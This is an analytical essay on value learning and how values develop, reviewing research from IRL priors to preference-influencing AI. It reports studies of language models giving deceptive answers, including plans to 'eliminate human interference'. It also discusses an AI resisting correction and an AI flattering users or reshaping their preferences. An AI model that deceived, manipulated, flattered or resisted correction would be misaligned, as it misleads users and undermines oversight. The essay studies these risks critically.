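One possible use for a theory of development is to supply an assumption about planning errors. Suppose a five-year-old keeps all her food 80% of the time and shares it 20% of the time. If she chooses according to what she values, with some randomness, the difference in value between keeping and sharing is

$$U_{\text{keep}} - U_{\text{share}} = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - b = 1.39 - b$$

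where *b* is the extra pull of food that is right in front of her, beyond what she values. With *b* at 0, she values keeping more than sharing. With *b* at 2, the difference is −0.61, which means that she values sharing more and fails to act on it. The same behaviour supports opposite conclusions, depending on a number that the learner can't obtain from the sharing game.

The American children said that they ought to share equally years before they did so. They may have valued equality but lacked the self-control to act on it, or they may have known the rule without valuing equality. If researchers could measure how self-control develops, a value learner could use a different *b* for each age.

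*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests getting such measurements by collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known. For example, nearly all children would rather have two sweets than one. If five-year-olds often take one sweet now instead of waiting a minute for two, researchers can estimate how strongly immediate food affects them and correct for it in the sharing game. The correction still relies on the assumption that children want more sweets, which few people would dispute.

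No record of development, however detailed, can replace such assumptions, because a childhood is also a series of actions. Someone who always did the opposite of what she wanted would leave the same record as a rational person who wanted the opposite things. Evidence from inside the brain might help more. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player who calls, either because she wants to win money or because she wants to flatter her opponent by losing to him. Observers could tell which from her reasoning if they knew what each step represented. Knowing which brain signals strengthen behaviour would likewise count against the idea that the village girl seeks out whatever she dislikes. Somebody would still have to decide how strongly to treat those signals as evidence of her values.

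The people who write the assumptions may treat their own culture as the standard of rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If the village girl hands her wages to her father, a researcher from the city might attribute this to pressure and set *b* accordingly, while her neighbours might say she is doing what she thinks is right.

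A developmental theory could also supply a list of values that people are likely to have. Nearly all children form bonds with the people who raise them, so a learner could start by assuming that the girl probably wants her father to be happy. The learner needs such assumptions because all three explanations in the table predict her behaviour equally well. If it starts by assigning the first a probability of 98%, that probability will still be 98% after ten years of watching her.

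A value learner therefore needs some prior, but not necessarily a developmental one. Assuming that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want would be enough to rule out the second row, and this assumption requires no knowledge of childhood.

### How many interviews is a theory worth?

Once a learner can interpret what people do or say, knowledge of other groups can reduce the amount of data it needs. Kim and colleagues tested whether data from other people helps, using their model of judgments about self-driving cars, in which each person's moral weights vary around a group average. They gave the model the first eight judgments from each person and had it predict the next five. Its predictions steadily improved as they increased the number of people from 4 to 128. A version that treated everyone as unrelated did not improve, because it could learn nothing about one person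 from another. The test put everyone in a single group, so it doesn't show whether data from other cultures also helps.

The same idea works one level up, with communities instead of people. Suppose an AI wants to know how much a new community values obedience on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. In communities it already knows, the averages centre on *m* = 50 with a standard deviation of *τ* = 10. Within each community, individuals differ with a standard deviation of *σ* = 20. If the AI asks *n* people and their average answer is *ȳ*, its best estimate is

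$$\hat\mu = B\,\bar y + (1-B)\,m, \qquad B = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

The ratio *σ*²/*τ*² is 4, so what the AI knows about other communities counts as much as four interviews. This table gives the typical error of the estimate for a community like the earlier ones, and for an unusual one whose true average is 90:

| People asked | No prior | With prior, community like the others | With prior, unusual community |
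|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 8.9 | 32.2 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 20.6 |
| 36 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

With one person asked, the prior cuts the error by more than half in a familiar kind of community and raises it by about 60% in the unusual one. After 36 interviews it makes little difference in the first case and still does some harm in the second. In general, the prior helps if the distance *d* between the new community's average and 50 satisfies

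$$d^2 < 2\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With four people asked, *d* has to be less than about 17 points.

The AI may also be too confident. If four people in the unusual community give an average answer of 90, its estimate is 70, with a 95% interval from 56 to 84 that excludes the true value. A careful learner would notice the problem, because under its prior an average at least that far from 50 should occur in only about one in 200 samples. It could then give the prior less weight and ask more people.

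A developmental theory would improve on this by replacing the single figure of 50 with a forecast for each community, perhaps based on its livelihood and family structure. If the forecasts reduced *τ* from 10 to 5, the prior would be as informative as 16 interviews instead of 4, saving the AI 12 interviews. To do this, the theory would have to explain three-quarters of the variance between communities. A theory that explained a quarter would save little more than one interview.

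This is a modest gain if the AI can talk to people. It would matter more for people the AI can't interview, such as small children or future generations, or if the AI needed separate estimates for thousands of situations. But researchers know least about communities like Kokwet and the Hadza, so a learner would rely most on its prior there. These communities are also the most likely to differ from the well-studied ones the prior was based on.

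### The same value in different situations

The interviews in that calculation cover obedience in general, but an AI has to act in particular situations. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared people's general values with their priorities in specific situations, using more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in general values questionnaires, including Schwartz's. They also answered concrete questions on subjects such as family and work, and said which values should come first in each case.

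The general profiles predicted these priorities only weakly, and a person's priorities could reverse from one topic to another. People with different values could also give similar answers. For example, two people might both advise a daughter to live near her parents, one out of duty and the other because the grandparents could look after her children. The estimates shifted when the researchers used one culture's data to estimate another culture's values.

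The concrete questions may exaggerate how much cultures differ, because participants answered only questions they had rated as culturally distinctive. Still, general priorities are only weakly linked to specific ones, which limits what a value learner can do with Schwartz's circle, even where the circle holds.

One response is to learn separately what a value means and how much each person cares about it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do this by giving each value *v* its own reward function *R*<sub>v</sub> and each agent *j* its own weights:

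$$R_j(s,a) = \sum_v w_{jv}\,R_v(s,a)$$

The method was tested on simulated firefighters and on drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. If real communities agreed on what each value meant, an AI could learn *R*<sub>v</sub> once and then learn only the weights in each new place.

Communities do not always agree on what a value means. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, describe an app through which people ask others in their social network for everyday help. A community of single mothers understood fairness as a balance between giving and taking, because they wanted to avoid members who always asked and never offered. A community that supported older people rejected this definition, since its older members mostly needed help and seldom volunteered. It understood fairness as dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.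 An AI that applied the mothers' definition to the second community would have judged the older people unfair.

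## Training AI on the way human values develop

An AI that infers values from behaviour learns, at best, what people care about when it observes them. Some researchers want to use the way values develop, either by taking an AI through something like the process that forms people's values or by teaching it how those values change. Depending on the proposal, "development" means a person's progress through moral stages, an upbringing, centuries of history or an adult's growing wisdom. In each case, somebody has to decide which changes are improvements, because a record of the changes does not show this.

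### Fine-tuning towards Kohlberg's stage 6

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually treat everyone's feedback as equally good. *Vertical Moral Growth* (2025) argues that the quality of feedback depends on the giver's moral stage, and proposes training only on reasoning at Kohlberg's stage 6. It reports that this cut deceptive behaviour by 80% in OpenAI's GPT-4o. A longer workshop paper, Taichiro Endo's *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment* (2026), also tests the method on Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

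The training works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes 50 moral dilemmas in Japanese, and an expert on moral development checks them.
2. The model answers each dilemma in its usual way and grades its own answer on Kohlberg's scale.
3. GPT-4o produces a stage 6 version of each answer, which appeals to principles such as justice and human dignity. Experts check these too.
4. The model learns to imitate the stage 6 answers, and then to prefer them to its own first answers.

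Two reviewers scored the models' answers to 20 new dilemmas. In a further test of 40 prompts, Endo put the models in a role where deception was permitted and asked them, for example, for a plan to "eliminate human interference".

| Model | Average stage before | Average stage after | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in Japanese | 4.7 | 6.0 | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, in English | 4.9 | 6.0 | 22.5% |
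| Llama3-70B | 5.1 | 5.6 | 87.5% |
| Llama3-3B | 5.0 | 5.8 | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.8 | 5.7 | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.5 | 5.8 | 50.0% |

Before training, GPT-4o had given deceptive answers to 62.5% of the prompts in Japanese and 45% in English. Unlike GPT-4o, the larger Qwen3 model gave more deceptive answers after training, rising from 22.5% to 37.5%. Endo concludes that GPT-4o internalised the principles, that the Llama 3 models learned only to talk about them, and that the Qwen3 models learned to justify deception in ethical language.

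The data support a weaker claim than this. The improvement in Japanese is too large to be chance, but the one in English, from 18 deceptive answers to 9, has a p-value of about 0.06. The increase for Qwen3-32B could easily be chance, as Endo acknowledges. The test also counted an answer as deceptive if the model went along with the request by planning deception or manipulation, so it partly measures how readily a model refuses. In Endo's example of deception by Qwen3, the model proposes to gain influence by promoting ethical AI in collaboration with humans. Another reviewer might have called that a harmless reinterpretation of the request, and Endo did not measure how often the reviewers agreed on this task.

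The models are also hard to compare because Endo trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, which probably adjusts much more of the model than the method used for the others. Endo thinks this is the main reason the results differ, but has not tested the explanation by training all the models the same way. Some of the paper's citations also need checking, because notes in its reference list describe two entries as only "plausible".

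Endo decided what would count as improvement by adopting Kohlberg's scale. Endo answers the objection that the scale is Western by saying that many philosophical and cultural traditions converge on justice, dignity and equality, and calls stage 6 a starting point. But people can agree that dignity matters and still disagree about whether a son owes his father obedience. The highest stages of Kohlberg's scale also depend more on schooling and social organisation than the lower stages do.

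### Does stage-like text show stage-like values?

All of these models scored at least 4.5 before any special training, although stage 6 was so rare in people that Kohlberg stopped scoring it. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, reached 5.8 and still gave deceptive answers half the time. Models trained on a lot of moral philosophy can evidently get high scores easily.

Work on Robert Kegan's stages of adult development gives another reason to doubt such scores. *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco, 2026) introduces a test in which people complete 20 sentences, such as "When a promise is broken...". The researchers first had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write answers for 23 imaginary people at stages from 2 to 5, six times each. Three language models, including Gemini, then identified the intended stage in all 138 cases.

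Real people were harder to place. Three raters with basic training in Kegan's theory scored questionnaire answers from 83 volunteers, and at least two raters agreed on the stage for 75 of them. A language model matched the human label exactly in 46% of cases and came within half a stage in 83%. Placing everyone halfway between stages 3 and 4 would have come within half a stage for 84%, because 63 of the 75 people were at stage 3, at stage 4 or in between. When the researchers tried to infer stages from people's ordinary chats with AI, the results hardly agreed with the questionnaire.

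Finally, 29 language models completed the sentences without being told whom to imitate, and Gemini rated the results. Newer models tended to score higher. The largest and most capable models averaged 3.97, compared with 3.55 for smaller ones. Xiao and colleagues say this does not mean that models have developmental stages. They use the ratings to describe text and do not claim that a user has to reach a particular stage. They also acknowledge that the test reflects Western research on adults.

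Their first experiment supports that caution. Gemini could write as a person at stage 2 or stage 5 when instructed to, so the stage of a text can't be a fixed property of the model that wrote it. Unlike a person, who answers these questions from the experience of one life, a language model has learned from people at every stage. To find out whether its values match its text, researchers have to test what it does when acting on those values requires giving something up, with prompts that don't mention ethics.

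### Raising an AI in stages

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) focuses more on when values are taught than on the highest stage. Developers usually train a language model on enormous amounts of text and correct its behaviour afterwards. Minai compares this to civilising an adult who was raised by wolves, and thinks it leaves in place harmful tendencies that users can bring out with the right prompt.

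According to Minai, people learn values in stages, starting in infancy. The values learned at each stage suit what the child can understand and do, and they continue to constrain the child as new abilities appear. For example, a child who learns to avoid tantrums is likely to become a more responsible adult. Minai proposes training artificial agents the same way, in stages of increasing complexity, with suitable lessons about values at each stage. A robot might learn not to grab before it learns to negotiate, and not to bully before it learns to manage other robots.

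Minai's position paper reports no experiment, and what is known about children only partly supports it. The stability of adults' values in rich countries fits the idea that early lessons persist, though it does not show when those values formed. Development is also less steady than Minai's account suggests. In House and colleagues' first experiment, costly sharing became rarer with age before it became more common, so an AI that closely copied human development might also go through a selfish phase.

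Researchers could test Minai's central claim without building a general intelligence. They could train two models on the same text and the same lessons about values, spreading the lessons throughout one model's training and giving them to the other only at the end. If the claim is right, it should be harder to make the first model misbehave.

Minai hopes to embed values so deeply that an agent would find it intolerable to violate them. This would be dangerous if the trainers taught it something wrong, because the agent would also resist correction. Minai does want agents to tolerate correction, but doesn't explain how agents with such deeply embedded values could do so.

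The trainers would decide what counts as good behaviour at each stage. Minai replies that no single set of human values exists for an AI to match, and that people don't expect perfect agreement from each other either. The goal is "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. That standard is sensible for theft or violence, but harder to apply to an AI that advises children in both the invented village and the city. Most villagers would object if it encouraged argument, and most city parents would object if it encouraged obedience.

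### Learning from nine centuries of text

An AI that learns today's values and repeats them to millions of users may help preserve today's moral mistakes. Researchers call this value lock-in. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes to prevent it by having AI learn how moral views have changed in the past.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers and laws. For each century, they trained two versions of Llama 3 on that century's text, and these 18 models stand in for people of the past. To measure a model's values, they ask it more than 5,000 questions and combine the answers into 19 scores. An AI then faces three tasks: keeping up with values as they change from century to century, predicting later values from earlier ones, and interacting with simulated people without holding back their moral progress.

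One way to predict values is to continue the existing trend. If *v*<sub>n</sub> is the share of answers that favour obedience in century *n*, a straight line gives

$$v_{n+1} = 2v_n - v_{n-1}$$

If the share was 60% in the nineteenth century and 45% in the twentieth, the forecast for the twenty-first is 30%. The same rule gives 0% for the twenty-third century and a negative share after that, so it can only work for a while.

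Qiu and colleagues compared two kinds of extrapolation with retraining the AI on each century's values. Neither approach was consistently better. They first used a training method that learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With it, retraining scored 31.7 on the prediction task, and the extrapolations scored 31.3 and 30.1. With a second method, which trains a separate model to score answers, the best extrapolation beat retraining on that task by 29.5 to 23.3. But on the third task, extrapolation with the second method damaged the AI so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. The researchers describe these results as exploratory.

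The simulated people are another weak point. Over 99% of the documents are in English, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends. Every model, including the thirteenth-century one, started as Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text.

On the direction of progress, Qiu and colleagues say that they are strictly "value-neutral" and assume nothing in advance. It is true that they do not list which changes were good. But their scoring does favour one direction, as the formula for the prediction task shows:

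$$U = \sum_n \sum_m \max_{k \ge m} \langle \varphi(\hat s_k), \varphi(\theta_n)\rangle$$

Here *φ*(*θ*<sub>n</sub>) stands for the AI's values in century *n*, *φ*(*ŝ*<sub>k</sub>) stands for people's values in century *k*, and the angle brackets denote the similarity between the two. Suppose there are three centuries, and an AI's values match those of one century perfectly (a similarity of 1) and those of the other two not at all (0). The AI gets three points if the matching century is the last and one point if it is the first. Matching a later century therefore earns a higher score, regardless of what people believed then.

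This is reasonable if moral change is usually for the better, but that is an assumption. It also matters whose history the AI learns from. An AI that extrapolated recent trends in how much Australians and Pakistanis value obedience would make opposite forecasts for the two countries.

### Evidence of lock-in

A follow-up, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), examines whether AI reduces the variety of human views. It defines lock-in as a population becoming confident in false beliefs because of feedback between people and AI. It uses a mathematical model to identify two causes: the feedback itself and too much trust in the AI.

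A simpler example shows how feedback can reduce variety even when nobody persuades users of anything new. Suppose a company repeatedly retrains its AI to match the average view of its users, and each time the users move 10% of the way towards the AI's view. The average never changes, but after ten rounds the spread of opinion is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%, of what it was.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* also looks for this effect in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with language models. It finds that the variety of concepts in the conversations fell when new versions of the models came out, and describes this as partial support. But people may have used the new versions for different tasks, and a narrower range of topics does not show that anyone's values changed. Defining lock-in by false beliefs also leaves out the cases that matter most for values, because people in the village and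 the city could disagree about obedience without either group believing anything false.

### Asking people which value is wiser

An AI could instead learn about moral growth from people's own judgments. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman propose this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They gather values from a group of users, record them on "values cards", and link the cards in a "moral graph". Each entry in the graph contains a situation and two cards, the second of which users consider wiser in that situation.

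For example, a daughter might want to leave her village. One card might be about doing what her parents ask, and another about understanding why they are worried before she decides. If people judge the second wiser, the graph contains an arrow from the first card to the second. With enough arrows, an AI advising the daughter could look for the card that people consider wiser than the alternatives. Unlike Kohlberg's stages, the arrows do not have to form one sequence that everyone follows, and they can point in different directions in different situations.

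Under this proposal, the participants decide what counts as improvement. This avoids relying on a psychologist's judgment or assuming that later values are better, but it makes the result depend on who takes part. Suppose 80% of villagers and 30% of city people consider obeying one's parents the wiser choice. With equal numbers from both places, 55% of participants favour obedience. With three city people for every villager, only 42.5% do, and majority rule would reverse the result. Keeping a separate graph for each place would solve this, but then the AI could not tell a villager who moved to the city which graph to trust.

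Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman defend the approach mainly by comparing it with an AI that just does what its operator wants. They argue that as AI systems gain more power over the economy and politics, obedient ones could wage wars or produce addictive content on request, while an AI guided by human values could look for solutions that benefit everyone. This is a good reason to want more than obedience, but it does not show that what most participants call wiser is actually better.

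### Which version of a person should count?

All of these proposals run into trouble once an AI starts to affect how people develop. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse the problem by extending the Markov decision process used in inverse reinforcement learning. Alongside the state of the world, *s*, they include the person's own state of mind, *θ*, which determines how the person judges what happens. Both can change in response to the AI's action, *a*:

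$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The AI can now do well either by giving people what they want or by changing them to want what it gives them.

In the paper's main example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he would hate beforehand and enjoy afterwards. Similarly, suppose an AI tutor can encourage the village girl to question her father's instructions. While she values obedience, each day of encouragement is worth −100 to her. After the first day she values independence, and each further day is worth +100. Leaving her alone is always worth 0, and without the tutor she would keep valuing obedience.

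Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment the AI should follow. Applied to ten days of tutoring, they give these results:

| Whose judgment counts | Value of encouraging her for ten days | What the tutor does |
|---|---|---|
| The girl as she is on each day | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | Encourages her |
| The girl as she is at the end | 1,000 | Encourages her |
| The girl as she was at the start | −1,000 | Leaves her alone |
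| The girl as she is today, ignoring all later days | −100 on the first day | Leaves her alone |
| The girl as she would have become without the tutor | −1,000 | Leaves her alone |
| The girl on each day, provided the tutor does not change her | Ruled out | Leaves her alone |
| Whichever version the designer considers correct | −1,000 or 1,000 | Depends on the designer |
| Every version, all of whom must be at least as satisfied as if the tutor did nothing | Ruled out | Leaves her alone |

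Existing systems follow some of these rules, usually without anyone choosing them. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks roughly follow the first. Training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles the second, which gives the AI a reason to win people over by flattering them or hiding information.

The rules that leave the girl alone look safer here, but judging everything by who she was at the start would tie her to the values she had at that age. It can even push people away from their original values. In another of the paper's examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became. The strictest rules often permit only inaction, so they would also prevent a good teacher from doing her job.

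Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics may not determine which influence is acceptable. If the story changes but the numbers stay the same, what looked like manipulation can look like help. Many city parents would say the tutor was educating the girl, while many villagers would say it was turning her against her family.

A theory of how values develop would be useful for the fifth rule, which requires a forecast of who the girl would have become without the AI. If the theory gives a 30% chance that she would have come to value independence anyway, a day of encouragement is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100, or −40, and the tutor should not encourage her. If the chance is 60%, a day is worth +20, and the tutor should encourage her. The decision depends only on the forecast, so an error of 30 percentage points could reverse the tutor's behaviour.

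Even a perfect forecast would only describe what was going to happen. If fear of punishment was going to keep the girl obedient, that would be the standard under the rule. Carroll and colleagues list this among the rule's weaknesses, because the AI would not try to help people do better than they would have done on their own. They doubt that any rule can define the best behaviour once preferences change. Still, they are cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

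### Limits on how far an AI may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that an AI which people use every day will inevitably influence them, so it makes little sense to treat inaction as the ideal. They suggest steering the influence instead. In their account, a person has several layers of preference, from passing wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values. The AI should try to improve the person's well-being while meeting five conditions:

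- It should not set these layers against each other.
- The person should approve of the result when looking back.
- The AI should change the person's preferences only so far and so fast.
- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

These conditions would rule out some bad ways of tutoring the girl. The tutor could not tell her that the cliffs are safe, for example, or make her despise the family she still wants to please. Looking back with approval is a weaker safeguard, because both versions of the girl approve of the treatment that produced them. Much therefore depends on the limit on influence, which Kanwal and Tran write partly as

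$$d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le \delta_{\max}$$

Here *d* is the distance between the preferences the person is expected to have at time *t* with the AI (*π*) and those they would have under some baseline (*π*<sub>0</sub>). Kanwal and Tran describe this as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far the person's preferences may be from the baseline at any moment. An AI could shift those preferences all the way to the limit on the first day, while one that took ten years to shift them slightly further would break the rule.

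They leave open how large the limit should be, how to measure distance and which baseline to choose. They accept that somebody has to make moral commitments about which changes are improvements, and they intend their framework to make those commitments explicit. They add that comparing the AI with no intervention at all may be wrong where a person's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. For education, they suggest a human tutor might be a better comparison.

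But human tutors differ too. Suppose a scale runs from 0 (complete obedience) to 100 (complete independence), and the AI may take the girl no more than 10 points from the baseline. She would reach 30 with a village teacher, 60 with a city teacher, and 55 with the AI. The AI exceeds the limit by 15 points if the designers choose the village teacher as the baseline, but stays well within it if they choose the city teacher.
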